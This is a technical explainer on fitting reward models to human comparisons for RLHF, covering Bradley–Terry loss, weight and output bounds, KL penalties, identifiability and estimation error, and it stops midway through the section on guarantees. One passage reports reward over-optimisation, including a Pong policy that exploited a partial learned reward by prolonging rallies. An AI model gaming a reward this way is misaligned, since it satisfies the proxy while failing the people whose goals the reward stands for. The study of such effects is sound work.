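# Linear and neural reward models learned from preferences, and how their weights are bounded

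## Fitting a reward model to comparisons

A reward model is a function that gives a numerical score to something an AI system has done or produced, such as a written answer, a position in a game, or a stretch of driving. Developers use one when they cannot write the goal as a formula but people can recognise good behaviour. People compare pairs of examples, an algorithm adjusts the reward model until its scores agree with the comparisons, and a second algorithm trains a policy (the rule or model that chooses actions or responses) to obtain high scores. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and is a common stage in training chat assistants. The designer of the reward model must choose the form of the score, the weights the fit starts from, and how large the weights or scores may become. These choices affect how stable training is, how far the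 data determine the reward, and how the policy behaves.

People are asked to compare options rather than rate them mostly for practical reasons. In *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) contrasts asking a person to rate the safety of a driving manoeuvre from 1 to 10 with asking which of two manoeuvres is safer. People find the second question easier to answer consistently.

Suppose a car comes up behind a slower one. In trajectory A (a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish), the car stays behind. In trajectory B, it passes the slower car closely. Two numbers describe each trajectory, progress along the road and closeness to the other car. They are 0.6 and 0.1 for A, and 0.9 and 0.5 for B. A person watches both and prefers A. A reward model that gives progress a weight of 1 and closeness a weight of −2 scores A at 0.4 and B at −0.1, so it ranks them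 in the same order as the person. A policy trained on that reward will give up some speed to keep its distance.

### From a preference to a loss

Agreeing on the order is a weak requirement, since a great many weights would do it. The usual approach also predicts how often people would choose A, with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write $R(A)$ for the score of A. The Bradley–Terry model is

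$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. In the driving example the scores differ by 0.5, so the model predicts that people choose A about 62% of the time. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

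Fitting the model means choosing the parameters that make the observed choices most probable, or equivalently those that minimise the logistic loss, summed over the comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log \sigma\big(R(\text{preferred}_i) - R(\text{rejected}_i)\big).$$

The single comparison above contributes 0.47 to the loss. If both weights double, to 2 and −4, the gap between the scores becomes 1, the predicted probability rises to 73% and the contribution falls to 0.31, although the order of the two trajectories has not changed. On any comparison the model already gets right, scaling up the scores lowers the loss, and the reduction shrinks as the scores grow but never reaches zero. Much of the interest in bounding weights comes from this effect.

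A policy needs a reward at each step of a trajectory. The standard assumption is that a trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards of its steps, $R(\tau) = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t)$, where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. A person then judges the whole trajectory, and fitting the model determines how the credit is divided among the steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this form on video clips one to two seconds long. The case is usually simpler for language models, where the prompt is the state and the complete response is a single action with a single score.

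Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability becomes $0.9\,\sigma(\cdot) + 0.05$ and stays between 5% and 95%. One mislabelled comparison with a score gap of 10 adds about 10 to the plain loss, but with this change it can never add more than about 3, however wide the gap.

### Linear and neural rewards

The driving example used a linear reward model: a weighted sum of features that the designer fixes before any fitting begins,

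$$R(\tau) = w \cdot \phi(\tau) = w_1\phi_1(\tau) + \dots + w_d\phi_d(\tau).$$

Here $\phi$ lists the features and $w$ lists the weights. If the features are defined for each step, the trajectory's features are their sum. With this reward, the Bradley–Terry probability that A is preferred to B becomes $\sigma(w \cdot \psi)$, where $\psi = \phi(A) - \phi(B)$ is the feature difference between the preferred item and the rejected one. A linear model learns from a comparison only through $\psi$. In the example $\psi$ is (−0.3, −0.4), and the person's answer means that $w \cdot \psi$ is probably positive.

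Linear rewards are easy to read. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports one run on Lunar Lander, a simulated task in which a small craft has to touch down on a pad, that gave weights of −4.98 to distance from the pad, −15.98 to crashing and 24.70 to a safe landing. A reader can check that these make sense. However, a linear model cannot express anything its features leave out. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, note that hand-crafted features speed up preference learning but are hard to design, and that an incomplete set restricts which preferences the model can capture.

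A neural reward model avoids that restriction by learning its features together with its weights. For a language model the construction is quite simple, as Lambert describes it. The developer takes a pretrained language model, runs the prompt and response through it, and reads off the hidden state at the last token, meaning the vector of numbers in the network's final layer at the end of the text. One more linear layer, the reward head, turns the vector into a score:

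$$R(x, y) = w \cdot h_\theta(x, y) + b,$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $h_\theta$ the hidden state and $b$ a constant that cancels in every comparison.

The last layer of a neural reward model is itself a linear model. The two forms differ in which parameters the comparisons can change, since fitting changes the neural model's features $h_\theta$ but leaves the linear model's features $\phi$ fixed. If the network is frozen, the neural model becomes a linear model with unusually rich features, which is how much of the theory treats it. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, take $\phi$ to be a pretrained language model without its last layer, and acknowledge that InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, went on training those features. Other researchers freeze the features deliberately.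 *From Weights to Words* (2026) runs descriptions of moral dilemmas and possible actions through a frozen language encoder and fits only $w$, by the same formula $\sigma(w \cdot \psi)$. Robotics also uses both forms. Dennler and colleagues learned features of robot behaviour from one group of users and then fitted both linear models and neural networks on top of them.

Training every layer gives a reward model more freedom than a linear one has, but it does not guarantee a better fit. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that on Anthropic-HH, a public set of human preferences between chatbot answers, a linear reward model ordered 66% of the test pairs correctly and a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 ordered 62%. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is small by current standards, so this is weak evidence about neural reward models in general.

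### Two papers from 2017

Linear and neural reward models, as now used, both date from 2017. That year, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, learned rewards for simulated driving from people's choices between pairs of trajectories. Their algorithm generated each new pair by searching for the comparison that would rule out the largest volume of candidate rewards.

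The follow-up by Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, states the linear form $w \cdot \phi$ explicitly and limits the Euclidean length of $w$ to at most 1. They reason that $w$ and any positive multiple of it produce the same preferences, so longer vectors can be ignored. This holds for error-free answers, but under the logistic formula, length also sets how decisive the answers should be, as the doubled weights above showed. The limit also confines the candidates to a ball of finite volume, and each answer cuts the ball along a plane and makes one side less likely. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024) kept the same limit for the same reason in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*.

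Akrour and colleagues used the same basic approach earlier in small domains, with rewards linear in hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues replaced the hand-made features with deep networks, so the novelty was mainly in scale. With 700 human comparisons per task, their policies nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks. With 900 comparisons, given in under an hour, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function.

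They used L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, rather than a hard bound. They tuned the penalty's strength to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. They also rescaled the rewards to zero mean and a constant standard deviation before the policy received them.

### What the policy does with the reward

After the fit, the policy searches for whatever scores highest, and it can search far outside the examples that people compared. The common safeguard for language models is a KL penalty. It charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it stood before this stage of training. For each prompt $x$ the policy $\pi$ maximises

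$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The second expectation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes it. The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

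The best policy therefore depends on the size of the reward relative to $\beta$. If two responses differ in reward by 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy shifts the odds between them by a factor of $e^5$, about 148. Doubling the reward without changing $\beta$ raises the factor to about 22,000. With no KL penalty, doubling the reward would not change which policy is best. So a reward model's scale, which the comparisons may hardly constrain, can determine how far a language model moves.

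The penalty is meant to contain reward over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising during policy training while the true quality stalls or falls. Zhu and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues' 2022 observation that the true reward first rises and then falls. Christiano and colleagues had already seen a policy exploit a partial reward in the video game Pong. When they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, the reward model captured part of the true reward, and the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any. This led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. Collecting new comparisons during training addresses the cause of this problem. A bound can at best limit how much the policy gains from the error, because it doesn't supply the missing information.

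### Where a limit can go

Designers can place a limit at three points between the comparisons and the policy.

Limiting the weights during the fit restricts which reward functions the model can learn. A box constraint keeps each weight in an interval such as [−1, 1], while a norm bound limits the overall size of the weight vector. In the driving example, a box of [−1, 1] rules out the weights (1, −2) but allows (0.5, −1), which orders every pair of trajectories in the same way but lowers the predicted probability for A from 62% to 56%. In a linear model, if no feature vector is longer than $L$ and the weight vector is no longer than $B$, then no score can exceed $BL$ in size. In a neural model, limiting only the reward head's weights does not by itself bound the score. The earlier layers can double the hidden state while the head halves its weights, leaving the score unchanged, unless a normalisation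 layer fixes the hidden state's size.

An output bound passes the score through a function with a limited range, such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which keeps it between −1 and 1, or the sigmoid, which keeps it between 0 and 1. The weights can still grow, but further growth changes the score less and less. If tanh limits the score of a whole response during training, two scores can never differ by more than 2, so the model can never predict a preference with more than about 88% probability, even where people always agree. (For trajectories with a tanh at each step, the difference can reach 2 times the number of steps, so the limit has little effect on long clips.) The bound also compresses extreme scores, so that raw scores of 5 and 8 both become almost exactly 1.

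The remaining option is to keep the fitted model but rescale, clip or squash its reward before using it to train the policy. Christiano and colleagues' normalisation is one example. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) also rescales the reward. It uses a linear program to find weights consistent with every comparison, then divides them by the sum of their absolute values. The driving weights would be divided by 3, which has the same effect as tripling $\beta$ under a KL penalty and doesn't change the best policy without one. Clipping is more drastic. If the designer clips at 5, responses with scores of 5 and 8 get the same reward, although the reward model still predicts that people prefer the second by a wide margin.

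The same tanh can therefore have different effects depending on when the designer applies it. During the fit, the weights adjust to it and may grow, restoring some of the lost contrast. After the fit, the weights are fixed, so the tanh changes only the policy's incentives. An experiment that clips rewards before policy training provides little evidence about constraining weights, and vice versa.

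### Stability, identifiability and robustness

A choice of reward model form or weight bound can improve one property while leaving another unchanged or making it worse. Training is stable if the weights and scores settle at finite values and repeated runs give similar results. Christiano and colleagues found that, in the robotics tasks, policies trained on learned rewards did about as well on average as policies trained on the true reward, but with less stable training and more variation.

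Identifiability is the extent to which unlimited data of a given kind would determine the reward uniquely. In Lunar Lander, two runs of the same method, Soft-TAC, both scored 0.84 for agreement with the preferred ordering of trajectories, but one gave leg contact with the ground a weight of 4.74 and the other −0.72. Individual weights can therefore vary widely even when agreement with preferences is good. This does not prove that the reward is unidentifiable, because more data might have settled the sign.

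A learned reward is robust if a policy optimised hard against it still does well by the true standard. Accuracy on held-out comparisons cannot establish this, because a trained policy produces behaviour that the comparisons did not contain. A policy can also develop faults that do not come from the reward. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) reports an experiment in which three small language models trained on rewards taken directly from human annotations, with no reward model. In an unbalanced version, the drift that all three shared correlated at 0.53 with the difference in length between responses, although the reward margin of the model at the centre of the network correlated with length at only 0.02. The proposed explanation is that each model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a general tendency towards long answers can spread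 even when the reward does little to favour them.

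## Mathematical analysis of what comparisons determine

If people compared the same pairs of items so many times that a developer knew the probability of every choice exactly, any remaining doubt about the reward would come from the kind of data rather than the amount. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, call a model identifiable only if no two different sets of scores give the same choice probabilities. An unrestricted reward function never meets this standard, because adding a constant to every reward leaves those probabilities unchanged. Comparisons often leave more than this constant undetermined, and only some of what they leave undetermined affects the policy.

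### Constants that cancel

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds on a choice equals the difference between the two scores. If people choose A over B 62% of the time, A's score is 0.5 above B's. If they choose B over C 73% of the time, B's score is 1 above C's. A's score is then 1.5 above C's, and the model predicts that people would choose A over C 82% of the time, even if no one has compared the two. The comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the three scores could be 1.5, 1 and 0, or 101.5, 101 and 100.

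The same reasoning works for any items joined by a chain of comparisons. Draw a graph with a point for each item and a line between any two items that people compare. Set one score to zero, follow the lines and add up the differences. In each connected part of the graph, this fixes every score except for one shared constant, and parts with no line between them each have their own constant. (With a finite sample, a unique finite fit needs more. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, state the condition: however one splits the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten one in the other.)

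Preference data for language models usually form a disconnected graph, because annotators compare two responses to the same prompt. Adding a different constant $c(x)$ to the rewards for each prompt $x$ therefore changes no predicted preference. Zhu and colleagues note that their theory extends to comparisons between responses to different prompts. Such comparisons would connect the separate parts of the graph, though responses to unrelated prompts, such as an answer about tax law and a poem, are a little odd to compare.

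If each response receives a single score, adding a constant $c(x)$ to the score of every response to a prompt $x$ does not change which policy is best. Under a KL penalty, the constant multiplies every response's weight $e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$ by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. Comparing raw scores across prompts would still be a mistake, because the preferences contain no information about $c(x)$. A developer who discards prompts whose responses score below some threshold may be selecting largely on this constant.

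Adding a constant to the reward at each step can change the best policy when the policy affects the number of steps. Take a simulated lander that can touch down after 10 steps for a total reward of 5, or hover for 50 steps for a total of 3. If every step earns an extra 0.1, the totals become 6 and 8, so hovering becomes the better choice. When people compare only clips of equal length, the extra 0.1 per step cancels, and the comparisons fit both rewards equally well. Comparisons between clips of different lengths would determine the constant. Normalising rewards to zero mean, as Christiano and colleagues did, also picks a value, but only by convention. If every episode in a task has the same length, the constant does not affect which policy is best. The same problem can arise in chat training if each turn earns a score and the policy affects the number of turns.

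### Scale depends on what one assumes about errors

The Bradley–Terry formula is equivalent to assuming that a person perceives each item's reward plus a random error and picks the item with the higher total. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that the distribution of this error is fixed, so the comparisons determine the reward up to an additive constant. Under this assumption, the size of the error sets the unit of reward, so a 62% preference must correspond to a reward gap of 0.5, and doubling every reward would contradict the data.

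In practice nobody knows how consistent a given group of people is. One can allow for this by dividing the score difference by a temperature $\tau$, so that

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{w \cdot \psi}{\tau}\right).$$

A low temperature $\tau$ means nearly consistent choices, and a high one means choices close to coin flips. Doubling both $w$ and $\tau$ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons determine only the ratio $w/\tau$. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) infer how much a user cares about each of 16 to 29 qualities of a text, then average specialised language models in those proportions. They require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one (that is, to lie on the simplex), which removes the ambiguity. If the data give $w/\tau = (2, 4)$, the entries sum to 6, so $\tau$ must be 1/6 and $w$ must be (1/3, 2/3).

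Shen and colleagues also rescale each feature difference so that its largest entry has an absolute value of 1. With weights on the simplex and the temperature fixed at 1, all predicted choice probabilities would lie between 27% and 73%. Estimating the temperature removes these limits without changing how the weights are normalised.

Consistency can vary widely between people. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) reanalyses 31,854 choices by 25 people judging which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. Because the experimenters set how much closer one bar was, the inverse temperature can be estimated directly. It varied sixfold between participants, from 0.45 to 2.70. Judging angles is very different from judging chatbot answers, but there is little reason to expect annotators of text to vary less.

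Noiseless preferences contain no information about the scale of the reward. If people always choose the better item, the comparisons determine only the ordering, so any increasing transformation of the reward fits equally well. Requiring the reward to be linear in the features restricts these transformations. Error-free answers would then determine the direction of $w$, but not its length, if the pairs had feature differences in every direction. A finite set of pairs usually leaves a cone of possible weights.

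Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, note that the best policy in a deterministic task depends only on the order of outcomes, but that choosing well under uncertainty also requires knowing how strong the preferences are. Suppose good, middling and bad outcomes have rewards of 3, 2 and 0. An even gamble between good and bad is worth 1.5, so the policy should take the middling outcome. If the good outcome is worth 10 instead, the order is the same but the gamble is worth 5, so the policy should take the gamble.

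Kaufmann and colleagues try to recover the missing preference strength from other signals, such as response times. They rank comparisons by apparent strength only within groups, such as one annotator's answers, and train the reward model to reproduce those rankings. Under suitable assumptions, such rankings determine the reward up to a linear transformation. In simulations with artificial response times, their method matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit while using 61% to 83% as much data. Xing's bar experiment supports the basic idea. A single choice contained 0.33 bits about which bar was better but only 0.0001 bits about how much better, while the response time contained 0.035 bits about the size of the gap.

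An unknown scale does not affect the greedy policy that Zhu and colleagues analyse, which takes the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Under a KL penalty, doubling the reward is equivalent to halving $\beta$:

$$\mathbb{E}[2R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = 2\left(\mathbb{E}[R] - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\right).$$

If two groups of annotators had the same values but one was more consistent, the more consistent group's comparisons would produce larger fitted rewards, and a policy trained on those rewards would move further from the reference model at the same $\beta$. So a value of $\beta$ tuned for one reward model can allow more or less movement when used with another.

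### Directions the features never vary in

A linear model's weights are also ambiguous if some direction $v$ satisfies $v \cdot \psi = 0$ for every feature difference $\psi$ in the data, because $w$ and $w + v$ then predict exactly the same choices.

The driving example from the previous section had one comparison, with $\psi = (-0.3, -0.4)$, and weights of 1 for progress and −2 for closeness. Those weights give a score difference of 0.5. The weights (−3, 1) give the same difference, because $0.9 - 0.4 = 0.5$, but they reward going slowly and staying close, and a policy trained on them would drive very badly. However many people judge this pair, we cannot use their judgments to distinguish these weights from the original ones, which reward making progress and keeping a distance. This is because the two weight vectors differ by (4, −3), which is orthogonal to $\psi$.

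More comparisons determine more of the weights only if they point in new directions. Since $n$ comparisons span at most $n$ directions, a reward head on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers needs at least 4,096 comparisons before the data could determine every weight, and more if the pairs resemble one another. Shen and colleagues use a Bayesian method, which updates a prior distribution over the weights. They prove that, given the part of the weights that the comparisons inform, the distribution over the rest is exactly the prior. Any apparent certainty about a weight in an uninformed direction therefore comes from the designer's assumptions.

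Comparisons cannot determine a linear model's weight on a feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its length, because the feature is the same for both responses and cancels in $\psi$. A feature equal to 1 at every step sums to the length of the clip, so it also cancels if all clips are equally long. If no linear combination of the features is a nonzero constant, a linear model cannot add a constant to the reward.

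Zhu and colleagues collect the feature differences into a matrix,

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \psi_i \psi_i^\top, \qquad v^\top \Sigma v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (v \cdot \psi_i)^2.$$

The second quantity is zero exactly when no comparison varies along $v$. Its square root is the semi-norm used to measure estimation error, so an error along an undetermined direction counts as zero, however large it is.

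Real data rarely leave a direction with exactly zero variation, but many directions may have very little. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define a connectivity degree that covers graphs, linear models and neural networks alike:

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test}}(f-g)}.$$

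Here $f$ and $g$ are any two different rewards the model can represent, $\Delta f$ is the difference in score between the two responses in a pair, and the variance is taken over responses to the same prompt. If $\lambda$ is near zero, two rewards can have nearly the same score differences on every pair people compared and still differ on the responses that matter. For a linear model, $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which is the variation along the direction the comparisons cover least.

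To test the idea, Pukdee and colleagues froze the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained a linear reward head on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. They measured accuracy on a shared test set from UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Average score gap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
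| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with the lowest connectivity did worst, although their score gaps were larger than SHP's. Pukdee and colleagues suggest a mismatch in subject matter, since both datasets emphasize safety more than the general instructions in the test set do. Connectivity doesn't explain everything, since SHP had the most but UltraFeedback did best, with the advantage of coming from the same source as the test set. The comparison also covers only four datasets and one test set. Pukdee and colleagues also ran simulations, in which accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low but not always good when it was high.

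### What each constraint fixes

Designers often add a constraint to make the weights unique. The constraint is harmless if it only picks one reward from a family of equivalent ones, but it may also exclude the reward people actually have.

If the score difference in the single driving comparison is exactly 0.5, the weights that fit it form the line $(1+4k,\ -2-3k)$, where $k$ can be any number. Applying four common constraints to that line gives quite different results.

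| Constraint | What it fixes in general | Driving weights that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Weights sum to zero | The shift, if each item has its own weight | (5, −5) |
| L2 norm equal to 1 | The scale | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| Simplex | The scale, and the sign of each weight | None |
| Box constraint [−1, 1] | Neither shift nor scale | Every point from (−1, −0.5) to (−0.33, −1) |

None of the four constraints allows the original weights (1, −2). A constraint can also give a unique but wrong answer. The unit norm leaves a single solution here, but that solution penalises progress, as does every solution in the box. The unit norm's solution is unique only at this score difference. A smaller difference would leave two solutions, and a larger one would leave none.

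With comparisons in every direction and the noise level fixed, the data alone would determine (1, −2), and all four constraints would only introduce error. If the temperature is free, the unit norm becomes harmless, because weights of (0.45, −0.89) with a temperature of 0.45 represent the same preferences. The box still doesn't fix the scale, because (0.5, −1) with a temperature of 0.5 and (0.25, −0.5) with a temperature of 0.25 are both inside it and make identical predictions. The simplex excludes negative weights, so the designer must know the sign of every weight beforehand and, in this example, replace closeness with distance.

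Statisticians have long used the sum-to-zero constraint, usually in models where each item has its own score and there are no other features. Wu and colleagues consider any constraint of the form $\alpha \cdot s = 0$, where $s$ lists the scores, and show that it removes the freedom to add a constant to every score as long as the entries of $\alpha$ do not sum to zero. Setting one reference item's score to zero is another such constraint. Both give the same predicted probabilities, and subtracting a constant from every score converts one set of scores to the other. With finite data, they differ in the reported uncertainty. Sum-to-zero minimises the total variance of the scores, whereas using a rarely compared item as the reference makes all the other scores more uncertain.

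Zhu and colleagues carry the constraint over to reward models with general features. They assume that the true weights lie in

$$\Theta_B = \{\theta : \textstyle\sum_j \theta_j = 0,\ \|\theta\|_2 \le B\}$$

The constraint is meant "to ensure the identifiability" of the weights. When the features are one-hot, meaning each item has a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere, the weights are the scores. Adding a constant to every weight then adds it to every score, and the constraint removes exactly this freedom.

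With general features, adding $c$ to every weight changes an item's score by $c$ times the sum of its features. That sum differs from item to item, so the shifted weights give different predictions, and there is no ambiguity for the sum-to-zero constraint to remove. The constraint also excludes ordinary rewards, including the driving weights, which sum to −1, and any reward in which every feature is good and has a positive weight. With only one feature, the constraint forces its weight to zero.

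Requiring the weights to sum to zero may still not determine them uniquely. If two features change by the same amount in every comparison, raising one weight and lowering the other equally keeps the sum at zero and changes no prediction. The bound $B$ does not resolve this, because it limits the size of the weights without selecting particular values.

Requiring the weights to sum to zero does limited damage to the theory, because a designer can append a dummy feature that is always zero and give it whatever weight makes the total zero. This leaves the reward unchanged and only increases the norm. The need for this trick shows that the constraint is tied to the one-hot case. The constraint is particularly arbitrary for the hidden state of a language model, because rotating the coordinates would change which rewards it allows. Fang and colleagues' survey describes a related difficulty when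 every item has its own score as well as fixed features. The item scores can absorb the effect of the features, so the designer has to add further constraints.

### Neural networks

In a neural reward model, even a reward function that the data determine completely does not determine the weights. Consider one hidden layer with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero:

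$$R(x) = \sum_j w_j\, \mathrm{ReLU}(u_j \cdot x).$$

For any positive number $a$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(az) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so multiplying the first layer by $a$ and dividing the next by $a$ leaves the function unchanged. Each hidden unit can have its own $a$, so a network with 1,000 active units has at least a 1,000-dimensional family of equivalent weights. Two training runs may therefore end with very different weights but the same reward. Comparing the runs requires comparing their scores on the same responses, after removing the constant for each prompt.

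Bounding one layer does not bound the score, because a larger incoming weight can offset a limit on the outgoing weight. Suppose a unit has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, so an input of 1 produces a score of 6. A box constraint of [−1, 1] on the outgoing weight excludes these weights, but an incoming weight of 20 and an outgoing weight of 0.3 satisfy it and give the same score. Training can then raise the incoming weight to 200, which gives a score of 60 without violating the constraint. To limit the score through the weights, a designer has to bound every layer and the size of the input.

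An L2 penalty on all the weights, by contrast, differs between equivalent settings. The weights 2 and 3 have a penalty of $4 + 9 = 13$, while the smallest penalty for any pair with the same product is 12, at $\sqrt{6}$ and $\sqrt{6}$. The penalty therefore balances the two layers and then pushes their product toward zero, which affects the function.

Current language models mostly use other activation functions, for which this exact symmetry may not hold, but the models have similar symmetries. Many apply a final normalisation layer that multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a trainable gain. Doubling the gains and halving the reward head's weights leaves every score unchanged. With this normalisation, a bound on the head limits the scores only if the gains are also fixed or bounded. Freezing the whole network below the head removes the symmetry.

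### Anchors

Additional kinds of data can supply what comparisons lack. The anchor paper by Fang and colleagues starts from a model that makes the problem worse. It gives every response a mean reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, to allow for disagreement between annotators, and predicts

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. One can now multiply all the means and standard deviations by the same number without changing any prediction, so the scale is free as well as the shift.

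Their remedy is to ask two extra questions about single responses: is it above a low threshold $\tau_1$, and is it above a high threshold $\tau_2$? Write $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the values at which $\Phi$ equals the two probabilities of a yes. Then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1.$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response clears the first 97.7% of the time and the second 50% of the time. Then $z_1 = 2$ and $z_2 = 0$, so the standard deviation is 0.5 and the mean is 1. In a simulation, the model with two anchors recovered both quantities, while models trained only on preferences did not.

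Because the thresholds are the same for every prompt, the anchors also remove the separate constants for each prompt. The two anchor probabilities identify the reward even without comparisons. The designer still chooses the units, since changing the thresholds from 0 and 1 to 0 and 2 would double every mean and standard deviation. The result also assumes a normal distribution and labels based on fixed thresholds. Existing preference datasets mostly lack such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them with another reward model or a language model acting as a judge. The anchored scale therefore partly reflects that model, including its mistakes.

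### When Bradley–Terry is false

All of this assumes that some reward function could produce the observed choices. Ten responses have 45 pairwise probabilities but only nine independent score differences, so most patterns of choice do not fit any reward function. Xing shows that a pattern fits if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. For example, no set of scores fits a pattern in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

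Pukdee and colleagues identify a way of collecting data that guarantees Bradley–Terry. If, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions $p_+$ and $p_-$, the model holds exactly with

$$R(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}.$$

If one system writes the good answers in a synthetic dataset and another writes the bad ones, the fitted reward distinguishes the two systems, which need not be the same as measuring quality. If the good answer is an edited version of the bad one, the two answers are not drawn independently, and the Bradley–Terry model may not hold.

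When the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, the logistic fit still converges to a definite limit. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant, the expected loss is proportional to the average KL divergence between the true choice probabilities and the model's, weighted by how often each pair appears. The fit therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true probabilities on the pairs people compared. They checked this with artificial choices that no reward could produce. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the typical error relative to the predicted limit fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the choice probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with a fall from 6.9 to 2.8 when Bradley–Terry was true.

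The closest Bradley–Terry model can rank items incorrectly even when the majority is right about every pair. In an example by Xing, A is better than B and B is better than C. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, perhaps because C's fault is obvious only next to B. If people compare each pair equally often, the model ranks B above A, because B's large win over C counts for more than its narrow loss to A. But for weak preferences in the same proportions, the model's order becomes correct once people compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs.

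Xing attributes such patterns to limited attention. People may split evenly because two answers are equally good, or because the difference is large but hard to notice. In effect, each pair has its own temperature. If these temperatures are unknown, any reward that agrees with the majority on every pair can explain the data, so even noisy choices determine only an ordering. If people also have unknown habits that can differ from pair to pair, such as favouring familiar formats, any reward can explain the data. A larger network or more comparisons of the same kind would not help.

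Some evidence suggests that real votes violate the cycle condition. Xing examined 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two language models' answers, covering 74 pairs among 32 models. The part of the log odds that no scores could represent made up 4.2% of the total, against an average of 2.5% in data simulated from a fitted Bradley–Terry model (p = 0.008). The effect was small, about 0.0034 bits per comparison, and counting ties as half a win raised the p-value to 0.06. The votes also combine many prompts and voters, and each score applies to a whole model. A reward model scores individual responses, so it could fit the choices on every prompt even if no set of scores for the 32 models fits the totals.

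## Mathematical guarantees and the size of the bound

A developer with 10,000 comparisons needs to know how far the fitted weights may be from the true ones, as well as what could be learned from unlimited data. Theorists have proved guarantees that hold with high probability and tighten as the data grow. These guarantees depend exponentially on the limit placed on the weights, which enters through the slope of the logistic curve.

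### How the bound enters the error

Zhu and colleagues study a linear reward whose feature vectors have length at most $L$ and whose true weights $w^\star$ have length at most $B$, so no score exceeds $LB$ in size. They minimise the logistic loss over weight vectors that obey the same limit, and call the result $\hat w$. Their Lemma 3.1 states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat w - w^\star\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}, \qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{-LB}+e^{LB}}.$$

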